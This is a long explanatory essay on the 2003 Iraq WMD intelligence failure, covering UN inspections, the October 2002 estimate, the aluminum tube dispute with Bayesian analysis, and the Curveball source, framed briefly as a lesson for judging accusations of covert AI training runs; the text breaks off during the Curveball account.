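# The 2003 Iraq WMD Intelligence Failure and Its Lessons for Accusations of Covert AI Training

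## Iraq's disarmament and the decision for war, 1991 to 2003

On 20 March 2003 the United States, Britain and several allies invaded Iraq. Their main public justification was that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, in defiance of the United Nations. UN inspectors had been searching the country for almost four months and wanted more time. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the war, concluded that military action was not a last resort. The invaders overthrew the Iraqi president, Saddam Hussein, within weeks, but could not find the weapons.

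If states ever agree to limit the size of the AI models they train, one of them may accuse another of secretly training a model above the limit (a covert training run) and argue that only force will stop it. Whoever has to judge that accusation will be in roughly the same position as the UN Security Council in early 2003.

### What the search found after the war

The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), a US-led team, looked for the weapons from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *Finding the Truth* by Duelfer, who directed the later part of the search. *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the companion chapters of the ISG's final report present its findings. Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and the ISG found no concerted effort to restart it. The group judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that same year, and saw no credible sign of later production.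 It did find a few old, abandoned chemical munitions.

Iraq's biological weapons programme lasted longer, under civilian cover, until Iraq abandoned it in late 1995 for fear that discovery would prolong UN sanctions. The searchers found no biological stockpile and no mobile production plants. Iraq did have banned missiles. By 2002 its army had the Al Samud II, whose range exceeded the UN limit of 150 kilometres, and Iraq was still destroying these missiles on UN orders when the inspectors left in March 2003. In the *Case Study* on Iraq that opens its 2005 report, a US presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb called the missiles just about the only thing American intelligence had got right.

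The ISG also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. He had no written plan, and the evidence consists largely of interviews with detainees, many of whom feared prosecution. The group thought Iraq could have made large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months of deciding to do so. President George W. Bush defended the war by citing the knowledge and intent that Saddam retained. Kerr (2004), in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, objected that the administration had claimed Iraq had actual weapons. Kerr added that Saddam lacked the means to pursue his ambitions in some fields and had no evident ambitions in others where some means were left over.

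### The ceasefire and the surprise of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and by the end of February 1991 a US-led coalition had driven its army out. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to accept the destruction or removal, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to renounce nuclear weapons and surrender its weapons-usable nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the chemical, biological and missile disarmament. The embargo on Iraq's exports, chiefly oil, would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had met these requirements. The formal ceasefire took effect when Iraq accepted the terms, which later allowed Washington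 and London to argue that a breach had revived the right to use force.

UNSCOM at first thought the job might take as little as 90 days, according to Kelley (2023) in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. The United Nations chronology of the inspections records that Iraq's opening declaration, on 18 April, listed some chemical weapons and 53 missiles and denied any biological programme. About its nuclear work, Iraq offered a few paragraphs on activities the IAEA already knew about. In late June, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots when inspectors tried to stop vehicles carrying calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnetic fields. On 7 July Iraq's foreign minister sent the UN an account of what he called a peaceful nuclear programme. In it, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq admitted enriching uranium by electromagnetic, centrifugal and chemical methods. In September inspectors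 acting on US intelligence seized documents that explicitly described the weapon programme. They spent four days in a car park before Iraq let them leave with the documents.

US agencies concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated effort to build one. Iraq had begun a crash programme that year to make a bomb in under twelve months, but inspectors did not establish this until 1995.

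The larger Western governments knew that Iraq had a weapons effort, but its breadth and pace surprised them. According to Kelley, who served as a deputy leader of the IAEA's team in Iraq on secondment from an American weapons laboratory, Western intelligence had followed Iraq's centrifuge purchases for years, and European newspapers had written about them. Some inspectors arrived with the serial numbers of the machines they were looking for. The IAEA itself knew less. An IAEA article on the first inspections describes press speculation but "no hard information".

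The discovery influenced American analysts for a decade. They had taken the lack of evidence for a coordinated programme as a sign that a bomb was far off, and they had been badly wrong. In 1997 an interagency committee on nuclear intelligence repeated an older judgement that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a weapon. The committee had no firm evidence that Iraq had started, but six years had passed since the war, and it could not say whether the five to seven years had already begun.

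### How inspections ended

The inspectors destroyed a great deal despite constant obstruction. The IAEA shipped the last of Iraq's highly enriched uranium to Russia in February 1994, and UNSCOM eliminated large stocks of chemical agent by the middle of that year. But the inspectors could not account for all of Iraq's weapons. In March 1992 Iraq admitted to 89 more missiles and additional chemical weapons, and said it had destroyed most of them on its own the previous summer. Destroying them without supervision violated Resolution 687 and left the inspectors checking claims about weapons that no longer existed.

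Iraq's credibility suffered most in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. In July, under pressure from UNSCOM's evidence, Iraq had admitted to an offensive biological programme but still denied having made weapons. After Kamel fled, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons and led inspectors to a farm holding hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, which it said Kamel had hidden on his own initiative.

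Support for the inspections was also weakening. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology that runs to September 2002, describes a split in the Security Council. China, France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions, while the United States and Britain insisted on full disarmament. In spring 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced that Washington would not accept an automatic end to sanctions even if Iraq disarmed. This contradicted Resolution 687 and, in the association's view, removed Iraq's only incentive to cooperate.

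On 31 October 1998 Iraq halted all of UNSCOM's work, including routine monitoring, as the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology records. It backed down two weeks later under threat of attack, but the renewed cooperation did not last. On 16 December the UN agencies withdrew their inspectors, hours before the United States and Britain began three days of air strikes, and Iraq declared the inspections finished. Bush later told Congress that Iraq had "kicked out the inspectors", which was true of the American staff in November 1997 but not of the December 1998 withdrawal.

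In March 1999, a UN panel found that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", that important questions remained, and that absolute certainty was unattainable. It also warned that the risk of rearmament would grow the longer inspectors stayed away. In December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Iraq refused to admit its inspectors for almost three years.

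### From 11 September 2001 to the invasion

Western policy in those years was containment, a mixture of sanctions, no-fly zones and the threat of air strikes. The British government called it broadly successful in February 2001, although smuggling was eroding the sanctions. Several witnesses told the Iraq Inquiry that the "calculus of risk" changed after Al Qaida attacked the United States on 11 September, and that governments felt bound to act on threats before they fully developed. The intelligence on Iraq's ties to terrorism gave them no particular reason to start with Iraq. In November 2001 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the government's agreed assessments, reported that Iraq had played no role in the attacks. The committee knew of no credible evidence that Iraq had passed WMD technology to terrorists.

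Bush nevertheless decided at the end of 2001 to pursue regime change, about nine months before the two documents later used to make the public case, the British dossier of September 2002 and the American estimate of October. The agencies therefore wrote both documents after their most important reader had chosen a policy. This does not show that anyone invented the evidence, since the belief in Iraqi weapons was years older than the policy.

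The British prime minister, Tony Blair, had legal advice that regime change was not a lawful aim, so he made disarmament Britain's objective and pressed Bush to work through the UN, with an ultimatum on inspections. In July 2002 the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service reported hearing that the Americans had already decided on action, and that they meant to make the inspection terms so demanding that Iraq could not hold up American plans.

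Most of the dates in the table come from the Iraq Inquiry. The date of Iraq's offer comes from the Arms Control Association, and the date the inspectors returned comes from an IAEA report to the Security Council.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2002 | Bush challenges the UN to deal with Iraq |
| 16 September | Iraq offers to readmit inspectors |
| 24 September | Britain publishes its dossier |
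| October | US agencies issue their National Intelligence Estimate; Congress authorises force |
| 8 November | The Security Council adopts Resolution 1441, Iraq's "final opportunity" to comply |
| 27 November | UNMOVIC and the IAEA resume inspections |
| 7 December | Iraq submits a new weapons declaration |
| End of January 2003 | Blair accepts the US timetable of war by mid-March |
| 5 February | Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presents the American case to the Council |
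| 24 February | The United States, Britain and Spain propose a second resolution |
| 7 March | Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, report to the Council |
| 12 March | London recognises that the second resolution lacks a majority |
| 18 March | The British parliament votes for war |
| Night of 19–20 March | The invasion begins |

The inquiry found that the American administration alone set the timing of the war. The inspectors were reporting that Iraq's cooperation was far from perfect but improving. France, Germany and Russia thought inspections should continue, but by early March 2003 the administration was unwilling to wait.

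Researchers still disagree about how many people the war killed. The Iraq Family Health Survey, a household survey published in 2008, estimated 151,000 violent deaths between the invasion and June 2006, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. A smaller survey by Burnham and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in 2006, estimated about 655,000 deaths beyond those expected at the pre-war rate over almost the same period, with a range of 393,000 to 943,000. Critics have attacked the sampling behind the higher figure.

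### The inquiries and what they could examine

Four official inquiries supply most of what the public knows about the intelligence, and their mandates differed a good deal.

- The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in July 2004 on how the agencies had gathered and analysed their information. It put off the question of whether officials' public statements matched that information. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2006) came back to the subject with a comparison of pre-war assessments and post-war findings.
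- The Butler review, also of July 2004, examined British intelligence on WMD, with instructions to concentrate on structures and processes rather than on individuals.
- The Silberman-Robb commission of 2005 had to explain how the American agencies could have been so mistaken. It saw every document they had used, including articles from the president's daily briefing, but had no authority to investigate what policymakers did with the intelligence.
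- The Iraq Inquiry, often called the Chilcot inquiry after its chairman, had the widest remit: British decision-making from 2001 to 2009, legal advice and occupation included. It was not a court and did not rule on whether the war was legal.

The three earlier reports all focused on the intelligence agencies because that was their remit. Their criticism is strong evidence about the analysts' work, but it does not clear the politicians, whose use of the intelligence the two American reports did not examine.

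### Fabricated and inflated emergencies

The case against Iraq presented an emergency that was both fabricated and inflated. A fabricated emergency is a claimed threat that rests on evidence someone knew to be false. In an inflated emergency, the claimed size, certainty or urgency of the threat goes beyond what the evidence supports.

Nearly all the American agencies' information on mobile biological plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whom the Silberman-Robb commission called a fabricator. Both the October estimate and Powell's speech used material from a second source, although American intelligence had officially discredited that source almost a year before the speech. The definition is met if someone along the chain knew the evidence was false, even if Powell repeated an invented story in good faith, so meeting it does not establish that any leader lied.

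A claim can become exaggerated without anyone lying. The commission thought it was reasonable, given Iraq's record, to suspect that Saddam still had hidden weapons. Over time the suspicion became a presumption, and analysts began to treat contrary facts as further signs of concealment. The estimate then failed to make clear to its readers how little evidence supported the presumption.

Each fault made the other harder to catch. CIA analysts gave Curveball's stories too much weight because the stories agreed with what they already believed, and the stories then made those beliefs seem better supported than they were. But the two faults need different checks. If someone had exposed Curveball in the summer of 2002, the mobile plants would have dropped out of the case, but the nuclear claim would have been unaffected because it rested mainly on a shipment of real aluminium tubes.

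## The October 2002 estimate and the aluminum tubes

The US intelligence agencies set out the nuclear claim, with the rest of their case against Iraq, in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint written judgment in which any agency that disagrees can record its dissent. Between 9 and 17 September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, four Democratic senators wrote to Bush or to George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, to say that no such estimate existed and to ask for one.

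Officials like to have about three months to produce a National Intelligence Estimate, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). They finished the October 2002 estimate in under three weeks. They built the text from existing agency papers, circulated a draft on 23 September, held one all-day meeting of analysts on 25 September, and approved and printed the result on 1 October. They had no time for the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that manages the estimates did not think the missing review mattered, because outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus".

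### The judgments and the dissents

Most agencies judged that Iraq was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program", meaning that it was restoring its ability to enrich uranium. They thought that Iraq, if nobody stopped it, would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009. The commission's *Case Study* records that the agencies held this view with moderate confidence. A reader could easily have missed that qualification, because the estimate's list of high-confidence judgments included one that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes.

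The agencies were surer about the other weapons, judging with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and chemical agents. They also believed that Iraq had resumed making mustard and nerve agents and had probably stocked at least 100 metric tons of chemical agent, and possibly as much as 500, much of it made in the year before the estimate. They admitted in the same passage that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile.

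Most agencies thought Iraq probably meant its small drones to spread biological agents, but the Air Force thought other missions were more likely. The most important dissent came from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). It accepted that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to maintain the relevant capabilities. But it said the activities it could see did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive programme, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. After reading the underlying reports, the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed with INR.

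The Department of Energy, whose laboratories hold the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the aluminum tubes were probably for rockets, yet it joined the majority in judging that Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear program. It based that judgment on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the movements of former nuclear staff, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, to which no other agency gave much weight. The officer who managed the nuclear part of the estimate questioned the department about its reasoning at the drafting meeting and still did not fully understand it. The department's analyst denied any political pressure but conceded to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not reconstituting.

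INR was therefore the only agency to dissent from the nuclear judgment as a whole. But the Department of Energy, which knew the most about centrifuges, had rejected the main evidence for that judgment, the aluminum tubes.

### From hypothesis to presumption

The agencies had been much more cautious two years earlier. In December 2000 they reported that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards restarting its nuclear programme. Early in 2002 they still estimated the chemical stockpile at 10 to 100 tons and had no evidence of large-scale production.

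Analysts' working hypothesis, that Iraq had kept some hidden weapons and wanted more, was reasonable given its record. The trouble started when the UN inspectors, the best source of information on the country, left in 1998. By 2001 the CIA had only a handful of Iraqi informants and none of its own reporting on the weapons programmes. Analysts expected Iraq to take advantage of the inspectors' absence and began to look for signs that it was doing so, which the Senate Intelligence Committee called "a hypothesis in search of evidence".

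In its *Case Study* the commission wrote that the burden of proof had shifted as a result, so that analysts now required evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Such evidence was unlikely to reach them. Officers who ran informants had instructions to find out where the weapons were, which assumed that they existed. Officers and analysts assumed that informants who denied the programmes existed were lying or ignorant, and valued those who described the programmes. Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons left. In twelve years the agencies wrote no papers on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his stocks to escape sanctions. The national intelligence officer for the region thought it would have been very hard to publish that idea even as a "red-team" exercise, in which analysts deliberately argue against the accepted view.

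The chemical estimate shows how analysts can turn a presumption into a number. Starting in March 2002, satellite images showed trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots. Some were tanker trucks of a type that had accompanied chemical munitions in the 1980s, so imagery analysts marked the shipments as possibly chemical. They counted many such shipments at about eleven sites. Weapons analysts inferred that Iraq was moving large quantities of chemical munitions and must therefore have resumed production. They set the upper limit of 500 tons by looking at the size of Iraq's stocks before 1991 and how much it could deliver. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, pointed out that the first step was weak because such trucks could also be there for fire control.

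The Senate committee called this "layering", which means building one judgment on another without carrying the doubts forward. If each of three steps has a 70 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier steps are right, the whole chain has only about a 34 per cent chance of being right.

### The tubes and the rocket

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a cylinder, called a rotor, so fast that the heavier atoms drift toward the wall. Operators can then draw off gas richer in the lighter isotope that a bomb needs. The rotor has to be light and very strong. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminum alloy. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes because of their possible nuclear use, so the order was a violation whatever Iraq wanted them for.

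The CIA reported on 10 April 2001 that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Energy Department replied the next day that they were more likely meant for a conventional weapon, and by 9 May it had found such a weapon, an 81 mm artillery rocket. A state factory called Nasser had for years used similar tubes as the rocket's body. Iraq had 160,000 of these tubes in 1989 and more than 66,000 in 1996, when it declared them to the IAEA.

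A foreign government seized about 2,000 of the new tubes that summer, which gave the agencies samples to measure. On 2 July the CIA asserted that the tubes' dimensions matched a centrifuge the engineer Gernot Zippe designed in the 1950s. The figures below come from the Senate Intelligence Committee.

| | Length | Inner diameter | Outer diameter | Wall thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm |
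| Iraq's rocket tubes, declared in 1996 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Rotor of the Beams centrifuge, a 1940s American design | about 900 mm | 69.85 mm | 76.2 mm | 3.175 mm |
| Closest Zippe rotor | 332 mm | 74.2 mm | 76.2 mm | 1 mm |

The tubes matched the rocket in alloy and in all four dimensions, but resembled the Zippe rotor in only one dimension. The NIE included a similar comparison, but it left out the rocket tubes and listed the Zippe rotor's walls as up to 2.8 mm thick. Energy Department analysts had contacted Zippe himself, who confirmed that the walls were no thicker than 1 mm.

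The CIA's main support came from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), the government's authority on conventional ground weapons. NGIC judged it "highly unlikely" that Iraq wanted tubes of this material and precision for rockets, and thought the tube walls were too thick. Its two principal rocket analysts later told the commission that they had not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. The Energy Department had published them in August 2001, but the analysts said they never received the paper. One of them learned of the department's position only from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which both opposed it. NGIC also should not have found the alloy unusual, because Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries made rockets from it. NGIC later conceded that lightweight rockets typically use this alloy.

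The rocket experts had never compared the tubes with the rocket in question. But they seemed to have ruled out the alternative, so CIA analysts became more confident in their own view.

Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's exact specifications as a check. The CIA turned the suggestion down in early September 2002 because, according to the *Case Study*, it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges and did not need the information. Neither the CIA nor the DIA obtained the specifications until well after the invasion began. The CIA's centrifuge analyst told Senate staff that he had twice asked a foreign government for data on the rocket and received none. The two accounts may concern different requests. Either way, the agency published its conclusion knowing that it had not done an obvious test.

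### Whether the tubes suited a centrifuge

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could make rotors from the tubes if it modified them, but the Energy Department doubted that anyone would choose to. The tubes' walls were three times the usual thickness, which would triple the rotor's weight and rotational energy. The tubes were also about half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990. That centrifuge, which German engineers had helped build, had a carbon-fibre rotor and could separate four to five times as much uranium as one made from the new tubes.

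The CIA answered, fairly, that Iraq would build what it could, and that old aluminium designs were the only ones it had built without extensive foreign help. The Beams rotor in the table is quite close to the tubes in length and wall thickness. But Iraq had tried the Beams design in the 1980s and abandoned it, and nobody had used it to enrich uranium beyond pilot scale. At the drafting meeting, Energy Department analysts asked which design Iraq was supposed to be following. The CIA's analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that it was not possible to say.

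#### How many machines

Centrifuges made from the tubes would have performed so poorly that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to produce enough uranium for one weapon a year, according to figures in the *Case Study*. A separate Energy Department calculation gave 12,000 to 16,000. At the time, only Russia and Urenco, a European consortium, were known to operate more than 10,000 centrifuges. Yet Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, by the commission's count. The Senate Intelligence Committee saw no reports of Iraq trying to buy the bearings, end caps and other parts that so many centrifuges would need.

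The CIA thought Iraq was over-ordering so that it could pick out the good tubes. NGIC, by contrast, argued that 60,000 tubes were too few for rockets, because Iraq could fire that many in less than a week of war. But Iraq's factory was making only about 10,000 rockets a year, so the order would have supplied it for six years.

#### Price and precision

In the NIE, the agencies cited a price of "up to" $17.50 per tube as a sign that the purchase was a high priority for Iraq. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 per tube, without the tight tolerances Iraq was demanding. Most of the intelligence reports put Iraq's price at $15 or $16, and one put it at $10. Pentagon rocket engineers told the Senate committee that aluminum was among the cheapest materials for a rocket casing.

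Tolerances, the permitted deviations from the specified size, were the CIA's best evidence. The Pentagon engineers agreed with the CIA that Iraq was asking for more precision than rockets usually need, but they also said the tubes would make perfectly good rockets. Inexperienced engineers often specify too much precision when they copy a foreign design. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* reports outside analysts' explanation that people who lack confidence in their own skill try to reproduce the original as exactly as they can. The tolerances were also looser than Iraq had required for its earlier centrifuges. If Iraq had meant to machine the thick walls down for use as rotors, it would have gained little by paying for a precise finish first.

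Iraq wanted the tubes anodised, or coated with a protective layer of oxide. The CIA thought this pointed to centrifuges. The Energy Department considered the coating unnecessary in a centrifuge and possibly a nuisance. Anodising is standard on missiles that have to withstand the weather, and Iraq had lost thousands of its older tubes to corrosion by storing them outdoors.

#### The spin tests

The CIA also hired contractors to test whether the tubes could withstand centrifuge speeds. By the time of the NIE, the contractors had spun one at 60,000 revolutions per minute, which the agencies described as a rough indication that it was suitable. In January 2003 the CIA reported that the tubes had reached 90,000, the speed that a Zippe machine of this diameter needs. Of the five tests in that report, four had failed or ended early, and in the fifth a tube had supposedly run at full speed for two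 hours.

In May 2003, after the invasion, the CIA issued a correction stating that there had been 31 tests and that only one sample had reached 90,000 revolutions per minute without visible deformation, in a run of 65 minutes. Three others reached between 95,000 and 100,100 and deformed. The Energy Department considered these results a failure. A working centrifuge has to run continuously for years, so the department expected a sound rotor to survive about 20 per cent above its operating speed, or roughly 108,000 revolutions per minute. A departmental analyst compared the CIA's test to revving a car briefly to 6,500 revolutions per minute and concluding that it could cross the country at that engine speed.

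The CIA had not asked the department to help with the tests. The CIA's centrifuge analyst told Senate Intelligence Committee staff that the agency had paid for the tests and was using them to prove "some things that we wanted to prove". The contractors who reviewed the tubes for the CIA in September 2002 also spoke to no other agency about them. They received a stack of papers from the CIA on the 16th and delivered a supportive report on the 17th.

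### What remained without the tubes

The other nuclear evidence was thin. The magnets, balancing machines and machine tools that Iraq was trying to buy all had ordinary industrial or military uses, and no report tied them to a nuclear customer. According to the NIE, many of the staff at a planned magnet factory came from Iraq's old centrifuge programme, but they had worked on electromagnetic separation, a different enrichment method, and were probably there because they knew about magnets.

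The claim that Saddam took a personal interest in the tubes depended on one report from a foreign intelligence service. Two CIA officers who attended the same meeting with that service remembered the conversation differently. Another claim was that Saddam had told Iraq's atomic energy commission that its responsibilities had doubled. The Senate Intelligence Committee traced this to a televised speech in which he praised engineers for their work on medicines.

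### The cover story

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. NGIC called this "a poorly disguised cover story". The CIA told senior officials that Iraq had invented the rocket explanation to hide the tubes' nuclear purpose, and might have taken the idea from press reports about the disagreement among American agencies. Yet Iraq had declared the rocket and its alloy in 1996, about five years before the order that caused the dispute. UN inspectors also came to favour the rocket explanation in early 2003, and the CIA suggested that Iraq was fooling them.

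This reading made the theory almost impossible to disprove. A good fit with a centrifuge would have confirmed it, and the tubes' fit with a rocket was taken as a sign that Iraq had planned its deception carefully. The commission's *Case Study* described a hypothesis for which "both confirming and contradictory facts" counted as support.

Iraq had told many cover stories, but an analyst who assumes one here adds a claim to the theory, that Iraq accepted a bad rotor to make it look like a rocket part. Jafar Diya Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991, told American interviewers after the war that the disguise would have been little use because Iraq had difficulty importing goods of any kind.

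### How far the tubes should have changed anyone's mind

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(order, if there is a programme) ÷ P(order, if there is none)

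These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a state has a secret nuclear programme, and that a state with a programme would order such tubes with probability 0.9. The odds after an order then depend on how likely a state *without* a programme would be to order them.

| Probability of the order without a programme | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 90% |
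|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 90% | 99% |

In the first row, the calculation is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 per cent. The tube order is weak evidence here because a harmless state would probably have placed it too. In the second row, the calculation is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent.

When the CIA told policymakers that every agency agreed the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge, it gave them a reason to believe the 0.9. They also needed the other probability, and for that the government relied on NGIC, which put it very low without knowing about the rocket. A state that already builds a rocket from exactly these tubes is quite likely to order more. The right-hand column shows another danger, which is that an analyst who is 90 per cent sure beforehand will be 91 per cent sure after seeing almost worthless evidence, and may come to think the evidence is the reason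 for that confidence.

Small errors in the ratio also multiply when an analyst combines several signs. The agencies listed several other signs, such as the secrecy of the purchase and the use of middlemen. Iraq bought many ordinary legal goods through front companies too, so these signs should have had ratios close to 1. Five independent signs with a ratio of 1.1 each would raise an even chance to about 62 per cent. An analyst who mistakenly gave each a ratio of 2 would raise it to 97 per cent.

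Iraq's denial can be treated in the same way. Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether it was guilty or really was building rockets, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the denial should not change the estimate of guilt. Analysts who took the denial as a further sign of guilt were being inconsistent. If a denial makes guilt more likely, the absence of a denial has to make it less likely, but nobody at the CIA would have become less suspicious if Iraq had confessed.

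### The defence of the analysts

Defenders of the agencies argue that almost anyone would have made the same mistake. Analysts had badly underestimated Iraq in 1991, and in 2002 they feared a similar surprise. They had also just been heavily criticised for failing to "connect the dots" before the attacks of 11 September. Other countries' intelligence services believed Iraq had the weapons, and so did many of Saddam's own generals. Only six or seven senior Iraqis probably knew that he had halted the programmes. John McLaughlin, the acting director of central intelligence in 2004, granted that the NIE's summary lacked adequate qualifications, but Kerr reports that he maintained that anyone who read the whole document would have found "ample material for serious debate".

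The commission accepted part of this defence in its *Case Study*. It did not blame the agencies for suspecting Iraq or for failing to discover a secret that so few people knew. Even an informant close to Saddam might not have settled the matter. But it criticised them for never considering that Saddam might have disarmed, and for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. It concluded that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know.

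The argument that other countries' intelligence services shared the American view is weakest on the aluminum tubes. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee agreed that Iraq could use them in a centrifuge after some modification, but noted that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear program. The commission quoted a description of the Australian assessments as "inconsistent and changeable".

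Anyone with the right clearance could have assessed the seized tubes without knowing Saddam's intentions, by comparing them with the rocket Iraq had declared. The Energy Department had done so by August 2001. Tenet testified that he did not learn of the disagreement until the middle of September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began. In the year to July 2002, the CIA had written at least nine more papers on the tubes without adding any new argument. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not see them.

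After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, although a few details did not fit neatly. Just before the invasion, for instance, Iraq was accepting lower-quality local tubes for its rockets while still demanding high precision from foreign suppliers. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. CIA analysts eventually accepted the rocket explanation too, but by March 2005 the agency had not published a correction.

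## False sources: Curveball and the Niger documents

The aluminum tubes were real and could be measured, but two other parts of the American case rested on fabricated evidence. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany falsely claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants, and a set of forged documents described a sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq. The intelligence services that passed on this evidence had not fabricated it, but several officials assumed that someone else had checked it.

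### Curveball's reports

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a chemical engineer whom American agencies knew as Curveball, flew to Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq had begun a secret project in 1995 to put biological production plants on vehicles so that UN inspectors would not find them. He said that Iraq had built seven plants, that one was working by 1997, and that he had been on site in 1998 when an accident killed twelve workers.

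The BND would not let American officers question Curveball, saying at times that he refused to speak to Americans and at other times that he spoke no English. In fact he spoke to the Germans in English and Arabic. Interpreters put his words into German, and officers of the Defense HUMINT Service, the DIA branch that handled human sources, translated the German back into English. The service sent 95 of his reports to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001.

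Defense HUMINT did not try to find out whether Curveball was who he said he was. Its officials told the Silberman-Robb commission that the service was only a "conduit", and that analysts would decide whether to believe the reports. Analysts can judge whether a story is consistent and technically possible, but the officers who run informants are responsible for establishing whether a man worked where he claims. The CIA's officers routinely try to do this even for sources they cannot meet. According to the commission's *Case Study*, Defense HUMINT let the analysts' enthusiasm serve as validation.

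### What the analysts checked

The CIA's weapons analysts did check parts of Curveball's story. Satellite images showed that buildings he described existed. American contractors replicated his design and found that it worked. UN inspectors had earlier found Iraqi military papers that mentioned "mobile fermentation". The story would also explain why Iraq admitted to its old fixed plants in 1995, since it would no longer need them if it was replacing them with mobile ones.

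These checks were weak evidence, because a chemical engineer from Baghdad could have described real buildings and a workable plant whether or not the project existed. One check contradicted his account, as images from 2001 showed a wall across the path he said the trailers took in and out of Djerf al-Naddaf. The analysts decided the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive American satellites.

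The agencies' written judgments still became firmer. In December 2000 they cited "credible reporting from a single source" and said they could not confirm that Iraq had produced any biological agent. By October 2001 the CIA's analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. The October 2002 estimate attributed its claims about the mobile plants to multiple sources. There were three besides Curveball, and each had supplied one report. One of the three withdrew his account in 2003, and the CIA discovered that another was not the direct source of statements credited to him. The third was a defector whom American intelligence had already declared a fabricator.

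The estimate also described Curveball as "credible". The drafters apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought someone had vouched for him. He also influenced the judgment on chemical weapons. A CIA analyst told the commission that much of the agencies' confidence about chemical weapons came from their confidence about biological ones.

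### The warnings before Powell's speech

Only one American official met Curveball before the invasion. In May 2000 a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA saw him for a medical test for exposure to a biological agent. The result was inconclusive. Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. Early in 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and they could not find him. In April 2002 another allied service that received his reports said it was inclined to believe a significant part of them, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. The CIA's biological weapons analysts knew about these concerns but did not change their view.

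The CIA received a blunter warning as the agencies were finishing the estimate, when the chief of its European division asked a German intelligence representative over lunch for access to Curveball. By the chief's account, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that Germany would deny all this in public. The chief passed the information on but thought it "no big deal". He assumed that the agencies had other evidence and could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

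On 19 December 2002 one of his subordinates argued at a CIA meeting against relying on Curveball, noting that Curveball's stories had improved over time and that he had become less helpful after Germany gave him residence papers. The CIA's biological weapons analyst answered that his reports were detailed, accurate and corroborated. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as "master" of the case. He wrote in his summary that American agencies and several foreign services had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review".

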